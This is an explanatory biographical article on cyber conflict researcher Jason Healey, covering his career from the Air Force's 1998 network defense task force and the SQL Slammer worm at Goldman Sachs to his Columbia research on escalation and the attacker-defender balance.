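# Jason Healey: career and writings on cyber conflict and AI

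## Air Force, Goldman Sachs and the White House, 1991 to 2009

Jason Healey is an American researcher on cyber conflict, meaning the attacks, espionage and defense that states and other groups carry out over computer networks. He worked for the US Air Force, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the White House before turning to research, and is now a senior research scholar at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). In his recent writing on AI, he expects the technology to bring back a kind of incident he handled in those jobs in the early 2000s.

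Most of those incidents began with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to get in or cause damage. The usual remedy is a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. The maker writes the patch, but each machine stays vulnerable until someone installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before defenders know of it. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. It works best when many machines share a vulnerability, which need not be a zero-day. Healey's employer lost internet access for a week in 2003 because of a worm that used a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months.

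### From the Air Force Academy to the Pentagon

Healey graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 1991 with a degree in political science. According to *Hacking Democracy*, an August 2016 profile in Columbia News, he turned down a coveted place in pilot training to compete for a job in signals intelligence, the branch that intercepts other countries' communications and protects its own side's codes. In a 2024 podcast interview, Strike Graph's *Cyber warfare and national cyber defense with Jason Healey*, he explained that he got airsick and expected to become, at best, an average pilot of tanker or transport aircraft. His own accounts contradict at least one online biography, which says he first trained as a fighter pilot.

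Columbia News describes Healey's whole career since 1991 as cybersecurity, but Healey says he chose the field around 1994, when the military was only starting to work out what it was. He also told Strike Graph that he was "never on the keyboard" and worked in intelligence, incident response and policy rather than hacking.

By 1998 he was at the Pentagon, working with Greg Rattray, an Air Force officer who wrote a doctoral thesis that year on strategic warfare in cyberspace. Healey (2026) recalls in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* that their job was to help the Air Force "normalize" cyber operations. That meant deciding whether such operations were a branch of intelligence or a form of warfighting in a new domain. Healey now thinks their answer made little difference, since the Air Force and the Pentagon changed their positions many times afterwards.

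### The 1998 task force

The Defense Department's more immediate problem was that nobody was in charge of defending its networks. A 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, had made this plain. John Campbell, the Air Force general who later became the task force's first commander, described it at *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), an Atlantic Council event that Healey moderated. For about six months, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) looked for ways into the department's networks, under rules meant to keep it from using inside knowledge. The team left a marker file on each system it entered as proof. The organizers then built a ten-day exercise around the access the team had gained. Campbell's main lesson was that no one was responsible for recognizing an attack, working out who was behind it and directing the response.

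A real case, Solar Sunrise, followed in February 1998. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey and his project manager Karl Grindal describe it as a large set of intrusions that seemed to come from the Middle East during a period of tension with Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to teenagers in California with an Israeli mentor. When Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre asked a room of senior officials who was in charge, no one answered until someone elbowed Campbell and he raised his hand.

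The result was the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense. The deputies of the four services favored the first proposal, which was to enlarge an existing warfare center in San Antonio. The Joint Chiefs instead placed a new unit beside the Defense Information Systems Agency near Washington, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019). The defense secretary signed the charter on 4 December 1998. A briefing from the time, the U.S. Air Force's *JTF Computer Network Defense*, lists the unit's tasks as monitoring incidents and threats, assessing attacks, drawing up protection plans, and directing action to stop or contain damage. The unit was not to start offensive action. It began operating on 30 December 1998 and reached full capability the following June.

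The task force could give orders to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, which was new. The information systems agency monitored the networks but had no authority over the services. The task force's operations chief, Colonel Larry Frank, called the new power "command authority" in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). The Navy objected to handing over authority automatically whenever a unit went to a higher alert level, and to a draft charter that gave Air Force officers both top posts.

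On 12 March 1999, Healey, then a captain on the Air Force headquarters staff, briefed his superiors in *Talking Paper on Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense* (Healey, 1999), one of the few surviving documents he wrote himself. The paper limits the task force's main jurisdiction to strategic attacks, meaning those that cross the boundaries between commands or services or have widespread or critical effects. It puts the task force at about 25 posts, with reinforcements to come from the reserves in a large attack. It also warns that dealings between the task force and the services might be "rough and acrimonious at first".

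Two weeks later the Melissa virus, which spread by e-mail, was an early test for the unit. The task force and the services' emergency response teams worked around the clock from Friday 26 March and had issued advisories worldwide by 7 a.m. on Saturday, according to Air Force News' *Task force takes DOD lead to stop computer virus* (1999). Within 12 hours, the department's central response team had a patch to block the virus. The virus had arrived just before a weekend, and Frank told Route Fifty that the department was lucky it did so little damage.

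Healey's own role is less clear than the unit's. Columbia SIPA's *Jason Healey* calls him a founding member, and CISAC's *Jason Healey*, a Stanford biography, uses the naval term "plankowner", a member of a ship's first crew. The 1999 paper shows him still at Air Force headquarters ten weeks after the unit opened, and none of the biographies gives the date of his move. He may well have first helped to set up the unit from headquarters. The Air Force gave him two Meritorious Service Medals for his work at headquarters and in the unit.

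Healey gives the fullest description of his work there in The CyberWire's *Nurturing Trust in Cybersecurity* (2024). In the late 1990s, predicting an attack on the Defense Department mostly meant watching network traffic for hostile activity. Healey and a few colleagues also asked what an intelligence officer would ordinarily ask, such as which governments were getting angrier at the United States, and whether an election in Taiwan or a meeting of the World Economic Forum was coming up. Their working rule was that physical conflict leads to cyber conflict, so a calendar of political events could give some warning of attacks. The field now calls this cyber threat intelligence. There seems to be no outside assessment of how often the early warnings were right.

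Healey regularly describes the task force as the world's first cyber command. In *Learn cyber conflict history, or doom yourself to repeat it*, Healey (2013) explains that it was the first joint cyber warfighting command, meaning that it drew on more than one service, and the first unit able to give orders to computer defenders across the Defense Department. The claim depends on the word "joint", because the Air Force had activated the 609th Information Warfare Squadron in 1995, with both offensive and defensive missions. In *Claiming the Lost Cyber Heritage*, Healey (2012) himself calls that squadron the world's first combat cyber unit.

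The National Security Archive supports a narrower claim, that this was the US military's first joint task force built explicitly around cyber warfare. Its account is not fully independent, since Healey and Grindal donated the documents behind it. The "anywhere in the world" part is also hard to check because other countries were so secretive about such units. What happened to the task force afterward is much more certain. It took on an offensive mission and a new name, moved to Space Command and then to Strategic Command, and in 2010 its successor became part of US Cyber Command.

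### Goldman Sachs and the worm years

Healey left the Air Force in 2001 for Goldman Sachs, where he was cyber response coordinator until 2003, according to Columbia's list of his jobs. Columbia SIPA credits him with creating the bank's first capability for responding to cyber incidents. Immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he was also vice chairman of the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which banks and other financial firms warn each other of threats. The Atlantic Council, which later employed him, says in its online biography that his efforts at FS-ISAC created lasting bonds between the finance sector and the government, but it gives no details.

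The Nimda worm appeared one week after 11 September. Healey (2026) writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that it was one of a series of attacks that took down large parts of the early internet every few months. The series also included Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Klez, Sobig, Blaster, MyDoom and Sasser. No state was behind any of the attacks, and teenagers were responsible for several.

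Worms could do such damage because nearly everyone ran the same Microsoft products. A single flaw in one of them, which security specialists call a common-mode vulnerability, let a worm's author attack many computers while knowing almost nothing about them.

Healey takes his cost figure from Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance and estimates economic losses of over $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Such figures are rough because they depend on how one prices lost working time. In 2013 Healey wrote that there was little evidence of disruptive attacks causing even blips in national GDP statistics. Both statements can be true, since a loss of that size over six years and many countries is small compared with their combined output, but his emphasis has changed. He told Strike Graph that his views have "sloshed back and forth" between thinking the danger overhyped and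 underrated, and that people who lived through the worms know how much worse things can get.

### SQL Slammer, January 2003

Healey describes SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, more closely than any other worm. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from traffic reaching monitored and unused parts of the internet, and their paper, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), provides the standard measurements.

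Slammer exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a related product, MSDE 2000. In a buffer overflow, a program receives more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess spills into neighboring memory, where the computer can run it as instructions. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit into a single network packet. An infected machine picked an internet address at random, sent the packet there, and moved on to another without waiting for a reply. If a vulnerable server was at that address, the packet infected it, and it started doing the same.

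Code Red, two years earlier, had also searched at random, but it had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Slammer could send as fast as the infected computer and its network allowed, and early in the outbreak each copy averaged about 4,000 attempts a second.

The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Growth slowed after about three minutes because Slammer's own traffic clogged the networks it needed to spread, but the worm still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they considered a minimum. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone caused canceled flights and cash machine failures.

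Healey's 2026 account is close to these figures but contains one error. He writes that the worm scanned over 90 percent of the entire internet in less than ten minutes. In the original study, that figure is the share of vulnerable machines the worm infected in that time. Scanning 90 percent of all addresses would have taken a little more than ten minutes at the peak rate. His argument does not depend on the difference.

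Healey's employer, which he calls only "the investment bank", followed its security team's advice and cut off internet access for a week while it patched, though it had no single switch for doing so. The dates match his time at Goldman Sachs. He helped oversee the restoration of systems and afterwards added up the cost, which came to millions of dollars. This account is based on his own recollection 23 years later.

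Healey says that the bank had a governance culture informed by risk, a strong security operations team and a program for managing vulnerabilities, but that none of it mattered against Slammer or the other worms to which he led the response. Slammer's speed partly explains why. In the journal version of their study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues concluded that human response had been ineffective. Many networks began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

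Healey blames Microsoft's insecure software. That is fair but incomplete, because Microsoft had released the patch in July 2002. A bank that needed a week of patching in January presumably still had servers without it. So a rich, careful organization had failed in six months to finish installing a patch that would have protected those servers. I think this makes the case more worrying than Healey's account does, because better software from the vendor would not have fixed the delay.

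### The White House and Hong Kong

Later in 2003 Healey moved to the White House of President George W. Bush, where he stayed until 2005. Columbia's list gives his title as director of infrastructure protection, the Atlantic Council gives it as "director for Cyber Infrastructure Protection", and his current Columbia biography describes him as a director for cyber policy. The sources agree more closely on his work. He helped advise the president and coordinated federal efforts to secure US cyberspace and critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems.

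In December 2003 Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, which set out federal agencies' duties for protecting critical infrastructure. A historical table from the Atlantic Council (2013) lists it among the policies that drove US cyber defense in the period. Healey worked on this subject, but neither his Columbia nor his Atlantic Council biography mentions him having a role in the directive.

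In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Network Solutions* (2016), Healey recalled a disagreement between two kinds of colleague in this job. Technologists reported what they saw on the network: threats moving at the speed of light, attacks that were hard to trace, and attackers with every advantage. People with diplomatic or legal backgrounds thought identifying the culprit was not so difficult, because they also looked at evidence from outside the network. Healey thought both groups were right about what they could see, but that policymakers had listened too much to the technologists. Slammer fits his view quite well. The infection was over in minutes, before anyone could act, but recovery took a week of ordinary decisions about what to disconnect, what to patch and when to reopen.

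He returned to Goldman Sachs in 2006, this time in Hong Kong. Columbia lists him as vice president for Asia crisis management until 2009, while the Atlantic Council calls him an executive director. He ran business continuity (keeping a firm working through an emergency) for the region and built up the bank's ability to manage crises there. The Atlantic Council mentions earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorist attacks, so cyber incidents were probably a small part of the job.

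## The Atlantic Council, a history of cyber conflict, and Columbia

Healey left Goldman Sachs for the second time in 2009 and worked as a consultant before moving into policy research. From 2011 to 2015 he was the founding director of the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which dealt with the overlap between national security and computer security. Its stated aim was to foster international cooperation and a better understanding of conflict in cyberspace (Harmala, 2013, *First-of-its-Kind Cyber History Book to Be Released Tomorrow*).

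Columbia SIPA credits Healey with creating Cyber 9/12, an international student competition, while he was at the Atlantic Council. The name refers to the day after a digital equivalent of the September 11 attacks. Teams act as policy advisers in a fictional cyber crisis and do no hacking. They write a brief, present their recommendations to a panel of judges, and revise them in later rounds as the organizers release new information.

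### *A Fierce Domain*

Healey's main book, *A Fierce Domain: Conflict in Cyberspace, 1986 to 2012*, came out in 2013, though some sources date it to 2012. The Atlantic Council's *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far…*, a draft excerpt from April 2013, describes the book as forthcoming, and Harmala announced the launch for 18 July. The 2012 date may come from the title, or from Healey's earlier draft of the excerpt, which seems to date from that year. Healey also co-wrote the *Cyber Security Policy Guidebook* (2012), which the Saltzman Institute at Columbia includes in its list of his publications.

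Healey edited *A Fierce Domain* and wrote the opening history of US cyber conflict and the closing assessment. According to the table of contents at Barnes & Noble, other people wrote most of the ten case studies. The first is the Cuckoo's Egg case of 1986, in which the KGB paid German hackers for information stolen from US computers. Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who tracked the hackers, wrote that chapter. Later chapters cover the Morris worm of 1988, Solar Sunrise, Chinese espionage, and the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. The last is on Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

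Healey argues in the book that cyber conflict has changed only gradually, so old cases still teach useful lessons. He divides the history into three periods, beginning in the 1980s, in 1998 and in 2003. Over that time, the ability to attack spread from the United States and a few others to many states and groups. His table shows attackers with the advantage over defenders in all three periods. He also pairs old quotations with recent ones to show how little the problems had changed. In 1979 an Air Force officer wrote that few security controls had ever kept a test team from the information it wanted. In 2008 a member of an NSA test team said the team got into most of the networks it targeted.

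Healey drew several conclusions that went against common opinion in Washington:

- Individual attacks can be very fast, but the conflicts that matter to states last weeks, months or years.
- Attacks had so far been either widespread and brief or persistent and narrow, never both widespread and persistent.
- Companies and volunteers, rather than governments, had resolved nearly every significant incident.

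He worried that a military fixated on speed would invest too much in automatic counterattacks and let increasingly junior officers strike back without asking permission.

The book's choice of cases makes the continuity look stronger than it was. The worms that Healey fought at Goldman Sachs have no chapter of their own, although his definition of cyber conflict could include the largest malicious disruptions. Slammer, which spread in minutes, fits badly with the book's picture of long campaigns. Healey could fairly answer that Slammer was an incident rather than a conflict between states. But he now expects AI to bring such worms back, and someone who read only the case studies would hardly expect that.

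The book seems to have been well received, though the available praise comes mostly from the publisher's side. Harmala quotes a review in The Economist that called the accounts "gripping" and took the book's main message to be that policymakers should be less secretive and more humble. The Atlantic Council's 2013 web page for the book, *A Fierce Domain*, carries an endorsement from Toomas Ilves, then president of Estonia, and describes the book as a text for graduate classes. Healey thought such a text was overdue. When he searched an official Air Force history site for "cyber" in July 2012, he found four documents and one video.

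### The cost of an insecure internet

With Barry Hughes of the University of Denver, Healey led the study behind *Overcome by cyber risks?* (2015), a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the Atlantic Council on whether the risks of being connected would come to outweigh the benefits. In the study's worst scenario, the world would forgo $90 trillion in net benefits from information technology by 2030, compared with the central forecast. This figure does not represent lost world output.

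The team used International Futures, a forecasting model of 186 countries. The benefits they counted were the technology industry's output, the productivity it adds elsewhere, and the gains to consumers from cheaper or better devices. The costs were security spending, losses from attacks and outages, and the benefits missed when people avoid a technology.

In the central forecast, or Base Case, past trends continue without a major shock. Annual costs overtake annual benefits before about 2020, at roughly 1.1 percent of world GDP. According to the Atlantic Council, Healey told reporters in September 2015 that annual costs had already overtaken annual benefits in the United States. Yet the forecast puts cumulative benefits from 2010 to 2030 at about $180 trillion, against $23 trillion in costs.

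Both results can hold because the model treats benefits as lasting and costs as one-off. The report explains this with a family dry cleaner that buys new technology in each of three years. Each purchase adds $3,000 to profits every year from then on, so the yearly gains are $3,000, $6,000 and $9,000. Its yearly security bills are $3,000, $3,000 and $4,500. In the third year, the bill exceeds the $3,000 that the newest purchase adds, but over the three years the shop has gained $18,000 and spent $10,500.

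Four scenarios then vary the Base Case along two lines: how far attackers degrade the internet, and whether governments or private companies dominate it.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Cumulative net benefit by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Base Case | Past trends continue | About $160 trillion |
| Cyber Shangri-La | Defense becomes easier and cheaper than offense | About $30 trillion more |
| Clockwork Orange Internet | Offense becomes unbeatable | About $90 trillion less |
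| Leviathan Internet | Governments divide the internet with strong borders | About $20 trillion less |
| Independent Internet | Companies and other private groups outrun governments | Close to the Base Case |

The $90 trillion figure depends heavily on the team's worst case, which assumed that net costs would reach nearly 7 percent of world GDP by 2023 and then level off because things could not get any worse. The data on costs were also poor. One set of estimates used in the report puts the cost of cybercrime at 1.6 percent of GDP in Germany and 0.02 percent in Japan. Both are rich, connected economies, so the eightyfold gap probably reflects differences in measurement more than differences in crime.

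Fortune (2015) questioned the assumption that costs do not compound, since leaked data might cause harm for years. This is a serious objection because the report's good news depends on that assumption. Zurich Insurance Group and the Atlantic Council acknowledge the uncertainty and ask readers to look at the shape of the curves. They add that even if the $90 trillion figure were ten times too high, the loss would still be about $9 trillion. Hughes, Bohl and colleagues (2016) later took up the same question in an academic journal article, *ICT/Cyber benefits and costs*.

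The scenarios are more relevant to Healey's later work than the totals. The best and worst futures differ mainly in whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The report also mentions artificial intelligence as one of several new technologies that might keep the benefits growing.

### Columbia and the case against brandishing cyber weapons

Healey joined Columbia in 2015. He directed a new initiative on cyber conflict there and stayed on as a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, according to the Saltzman Institute's *Senior research scholar will direct new initiative on cyber-conflict*. He also worked on the New York Cyber Task Force, which looked for ways to make the internet easier to defend. His closest collaborator on conflict between states was Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on how states misread each other. The Defense Department's Minerva program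 funded their joint project, *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict* (Jervis and Healey, 2022), although both men were skeptical of the department's cyber strategy.

That strategy had long drawn on the Cold War idea that a country prevents attacks by having fearsome weapons and being clearly willing to use them. Healey told Columbia News in 2016 that there was very little evidence that rivals backed down when a country brandished cyber capabilities. He said they instead sped up their own programs and operations.

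*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) gives the fullest version of his reasoning. It starts from the problem that a foreign presence in a network could mean spying, defense or preparation for an attack, so the victim has reason to fear the worst and build up its own forces. The intruding state then sees a growing threat and responds in turn. Secrecy makes this worse because few officials know both what their country is suffering and what it is doing to others, so each side can sincerely believe that it is only hitting back.

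Boasting can also invite a first strike if the boaster has weak defenses. Healey compares the United States to a gunfighter who keeps showing off his pistols, which gives anyone expecting a fight more reason to draw first. He takes the underlying point from Cold War studies of American bombers based near the Soviet Union, which were both threatening and easy to destroy.

Iran is Healey's main example. It aimed its cyber operations almost entirely at dissidents until Stuxnet, then raced to build capabilities and use them against other states. But Stuxnet was a covert attack, so the case is good evidence that attacks provoke adversaries and weaker evidence that shows of strength do.

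Healey and Jervis also point to a long buildup of cyber forces. The central US force grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and many other countries founded cyber commands. The growing importance of computers could explain this expansion, but Healey and Jervis respond that states also became bolder with old techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both US presidential campaigns in 2008 and only collected information, whereas Russia released stolen e-mails in 2016 to influence the election. This shows more audacity, but not how much American behavior contributed to it.

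### Persistent engagement

In 2018 US Cyber Command itself moved away from the Cold War model. That year it became a full combatant command and announced a new concept called persistent engagement, as Schneider (2019) describes in *Persistent Engagement*. The concept involves staying in constant contact with adversaries inside networks and disrupting their operations, rather than holding weapons in reserve as a threat.

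The theory came largely from the scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett. They argue that states in cyberspace are always in contact, so a strategy of restraint gives the initiative to the other side. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* makes a similar case, on the grounds that a country could lose relative power without losing a war. Under the theory, constant disruption should force adversaries to spend more on defense and less on attack. Over many encounters, both sides should also learn what the other will tolerate, and their behavior should become more stable.

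Healey's 2019 paper in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, "The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace", questioned the last step of the theory. The theory depends on negative feedback, in which a push in one direction produces a correction, as in a thermostat. Healey thought the strategy might produce positive feedback instead, with adversaries treating the new American posture as a challenge to meet. In 2018 he had asked Cyber Command to say how long success would take and what would count as failure, since otherwise it could always ask for a little more freedom to act.

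He approved of at least one such operation. A Lawfare article defending the strategy quotes him as saying, of a US operation against Russian interference in the 2018 elections, that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you." But he doubted whether many such successes would add up to stability.

By 2026 Healey was more confident that repeated encounters would not teach rival states limits. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) point out that hostile activity by states had not obviously fallen after eight years. They think the theory fails because the rivals want incompatible things. Russia's leadership feels safer when the West is unstable, China wants foreign technology and a hold over US infrastructure, and the United States does not want to give up its lead. Repeated encounters teach limits only if both sides agree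 on what counts as a violation, and these rivals do not.

A defender of the strategy could reply that attacks might have been worse without it, and that its best results may be secret. Healey and Snyder accept that some successes may be secret, but answer that Cyber Command promised a more stable cyberspace, which outsiders should be able to see. Looking for that stability is a fair test of the promise, though it cannot show what the strategy prevented.

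Healey and Snyder's preferred counterexample is a diplomatic success, China's sharp reduction in its theft of commercial secrets after sustained pressure from the Obama administration. They call it one of the steepest drops in adversary activity. In the Carnegie Council's *Cybersecurity, Norms, & Regulations, with Jason Healey* (2020), Healey conceded that China might no longer be living up to the agreement.

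### When cyber operations calm a crisis and when they inflame it

No state is publicly known to have answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force, which is a strong point in favor of Healey's critics. Research summarized by the Atlantic Council, including war games, surveys and case studies, has found little support for the idea that cyber operations cause escalation. Healey and Jervis accept this record, but they argue that it comes from a period of unusual calm between the great powers and may not hold in a tenser one.

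They say cyber operations work as a "pressure release" in calm conditions. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down a US drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead, which gave him a way to act without killing anyone, and Iran did not respond with violence.

Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could change. In "Spark", rivals grow bolder in cyberspace until one of them miscalculates and causes a wider crisis. In "Pull Out the Big Guns", a crisis begins for other reasons, and states use capabilities they had held back. In the "Escalation Inversion" of the paper's title, the qualities that made cyber operations calming make them tempting as a first strike.

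Healey explained the inversion to the Carnegie Council with the example of a war that everyone expects to start on Saturday. A cyber weapon often depends on a vulnerability that the other side could patch, so the attacker wants to use it on Friday. The other side can work this out too, so it has a reason to attack on Thursday, even if neither side wanted a war that week.

The two camps even disagree about what to conclude from a survey in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Optimists think this reluctance helps prevent escalation. Healey and Jervis worry that it would tempt an enemy to attack. That would lead to war only if the enemy counted on American restraint and was wrong. This could well happen, because a peacetime survey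 of the public is a poor guide to what a government would do in a crisis.

The evidence for the calming effect is much better than the evidence for the inversion. Decades of incidents support the calming effect, while the case for the inversion rests on the judgment of former officials and on historical analogies, such as Pearl Harbor and the mobilizations of 1914. Healey and Jervis call their view that cyber conflict tends toward positive feedback preliminary. Healey and Singh still considered the question open in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025), calling it one of the most debated in the field.

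### Return to the White House

Healey returned to government during this debate. Columbia SIPA says he became a founding member of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director in 2022. Congress had created the office in 2021 to advise the president and coordinate cyber policy across federal agencies. Its first director took office that summer, so "founding member" presumably means Healey was among the early staff.

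His title and exact dates are harder to establish. The biographical note in his 2026 article with Snyder includes the same description but gives neither. The Saltzman Institute lists articles by him from January, March, July and September 2022, then nothing until April 2023. A few months at the White House in late 2022 would fit that gap, but he may also have worked there while still publishing.

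## Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and how to measure it

In March 2023 the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that aimed to shift the advantage in cyberspace from attackers to defenders, a goal Healey had promoted for years. Healey and Jain (2025) write in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* that the strategy drew on earlier Columbia research in defining success this way. This is Healey's own account of his influence, but it is plausible, since he had joined the White House cyber office the year before the strategy came out.

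Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same effort under specified conditions. Healey has long thought that attackers have the advantage across the internet as a whole. Much of his work at Columbia is about what could change that and how to tell if it has.

### The New York Cyber Task Force

In fall 2015, SIPA brought together about 30 executives, former officials and academics as the New York Cyber Task Force. Greg Rattray, Healey's colleague at the Pentagon in 1998 and by then at JPMorgan Chase, was one of its three co-chairs. Healey previewed much of the group's work in *Defense at Hyperscale* (Healey, 2016), a paper for the Black Hat security conference. The group released its report on 28 September 2017. Columbia SIPA's press release, *New York Cyber Task Force Recommends New Strategies for Defending Cyberspace*, names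 Healey as lead author, but CyberScoop cites a member, Ed Amoroso, as saying the principals wrote the entire report themselves.

The task force gave many reasons for the attackers' advantage, and Healey listed thirteen in The Cipher Brief's *The Attacker Has the Advantage in Cyberspace. Can We Fix That?* The internet's designers deliberately made it open. Software companies face few consequences for selling insecure products, and most buyers cannot judge how secure a product is. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to cover all of them. Criminals can also work from countries that will not arrest them. Healey pointed out that most of these problems come from design choices and other decisions, so people could change them.

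In *Building a Defensible Cyberspace* (2017), the New York Cyber Task Force judged defensive measures by their leverage, meaning the most advantage over attackers at the greatest scale and least cost. By this test, a dollar of defense should force attackers to spend considerably more than a dollar to defeat it, and the measure should work easily, or even automatically, across many organizations or the whole internet.

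In the task force's view, cloud computing passes this test because a provider can secure one set of systems instead of the hundreds or thousands its customers would otherwise run. A policy example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's advice that listed companies disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. It took only about 2,500 words and relied on governance companies already had. Checklist compliance fails the test because it often takes defenders far more effort than attackers need to get around it.

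The task force also recommended faster patching. Releasing a patch has great leverage in principle, but much of it is lost when thousands of IT departments each have to test and install the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft had already released a patch that would have stopped it, but organizations took an average of 12 weeks to install patches. Healey's bank had the same problem with SQL Slammer.

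The New York Cyber Task Force reviewed more than 100 defensive innovations from the previous fifty years. It chose them from research, interviews and its members' experience, so leverage is more a rule of thumb than a measured quantity. The task force also did not endorse some measures aimed at the causes it had identified. For example, it blamed the market for rewarding insecure software but did not endorse making software manufacturers liable for it.

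### Five frameworks and the log4j flaw

Healey tried to make the claim that attackers have the advantage more precise in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021). The essay appeared on 22 December 2021, while defenders were struggling with a vulnerability in log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. Curious hackers and criminals exploited it first, followed by state operators from China, Iran, North Korea and Turkey.

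Healey argued that the balance looks different depending on which attackers and defenders one compares. He separated five frameworks and used log4j to illustrate them:

| Framework | What it compares | Example with log4j |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | One system, or a small group of systems, against a threat | Patching the flaw on a single system |
| Dyadic-actor | One attacker against one defender | Russian military intelligence tries to use the flaw in a particular operation |
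| Operational | Rival forces working against each other inside networks | US Cyber Command tries to stop that operation |
| Strategic | One state's campaigns against another state | The operation sabotages Ukrainian computers as part of an invasion, or instead of one |
| Systemwide | All attackers against all defenders | The global effort to patch tens of millions of systems |

Defenders can do well in one framework and badly in another. Healey uses the term "security one percent" for the few organizations with the money and skill to defend themselves well. Such an organization might find and patch all its copies of log4j, but it still depends on suppliers and customers that can't do the same.

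Healey calls the balance in the last row of the table "systemwide advantage." It matters most for one-to-multitude attacks, in which one success harms hundreds or thousands of victims. In the SolarWinds case, Russian spies reached 18,000 of one company's customers by tampering with its software. Shared software makes such attacks possible. Healey cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once 43 percent of machines had the same exploitable flaw, and Microsoft's market share was well above that.

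Healey also proposed measures of the systemwide balance, including cybercrime profits and the time defenders take to find intruders. Defenders had gained ground on some of these measures. The early internet had only two exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and by 2021 it had more than 1,100, which made it much harder to disrupt as a whole. But researchers studying patching found that attackers lead before a patch exists, defenders catch up just after its release, and attackers regain the advantage in the long run because so many machines stay unpatched.

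### Why scholars and practitioners disagree

Scholars of conflict between states tend to worry less about attackers' advantages than security practitioners do. Healey thinks this is partly because the two groups count different things. One of the most complete academic datasets contained 267 incidents over a decade, while one of the main computer security databases recorded almost 30,000 confirmed incidents in one year, and its analysis covered 5,258 breaches. The scholars mostly studied sabotage or coercion by military and intelligence forces, while the practitioners included ordinary crime. Even a single case can be hard to count, as with SolarWinds, which could be one campaign, 110 active intrusions or 18,000 potential ones.

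This contrast explains the disagreement but does not settle it. Most of the 5,258 breaches were probably events that no government would call conflict, and a count of breaches leaves out the attacks that failed. The larger number is therefore weak evidence that attackers have the advantage, though it is good evidence that state campaigns are a small and unusual sample.

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell scholar of science and technology, rejects the idea that offense has a general advantage. Her 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. Both values depend on who the adversaries are and what they want. Slayton concludes that the offense-defense balance makes sense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

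She accepts that complexity helps attackers, since defenders of a large system are unlikely to find all its vulnerabilities first. But a skilled organization can offset much of this advantage by checking software before release, scanning for flaws and installing updates. She therefore attributes most failures of defense to poor management. Attackers' costs also rise steeply when they want a precise physical effect. By her analysis, Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the Iranian nuclear program by less than three months.

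Healey places Slayton's work in the dyadic-actor framework. He also warns against drawing general lessons from Stuxnet, comparing this to studying the global car industry through Rolls-Royce. The main question is whether it makes sense to add up the separate contests. Slayton's approach suits Stuxnet, where the attackers had one target and spent heavily on it. It suits log4j less well, because a single discovery changed the odds in millions of contests at once.

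Her point about management is harder to answer. Healey's "security one percent" consists largely of organizations that do what she recommends, but by his account, good management did not protect his own bank from SQL Slammer.

### Are defenders winning?

Healey then looked for data. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility* (2024), he argued that the United States needed better metrics to tell whether deterrence was working, and to separate its effects from those of a more defensible internet. In the slide presentation *Is Defense Winning?* (2024), Healey, Jain and Dab then set out a scale. At one end, attackers struggle to achieve even simple goals against poorly funded organizations. At the other, even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks. Defense is "winning" if it moves steadily toward the first end.

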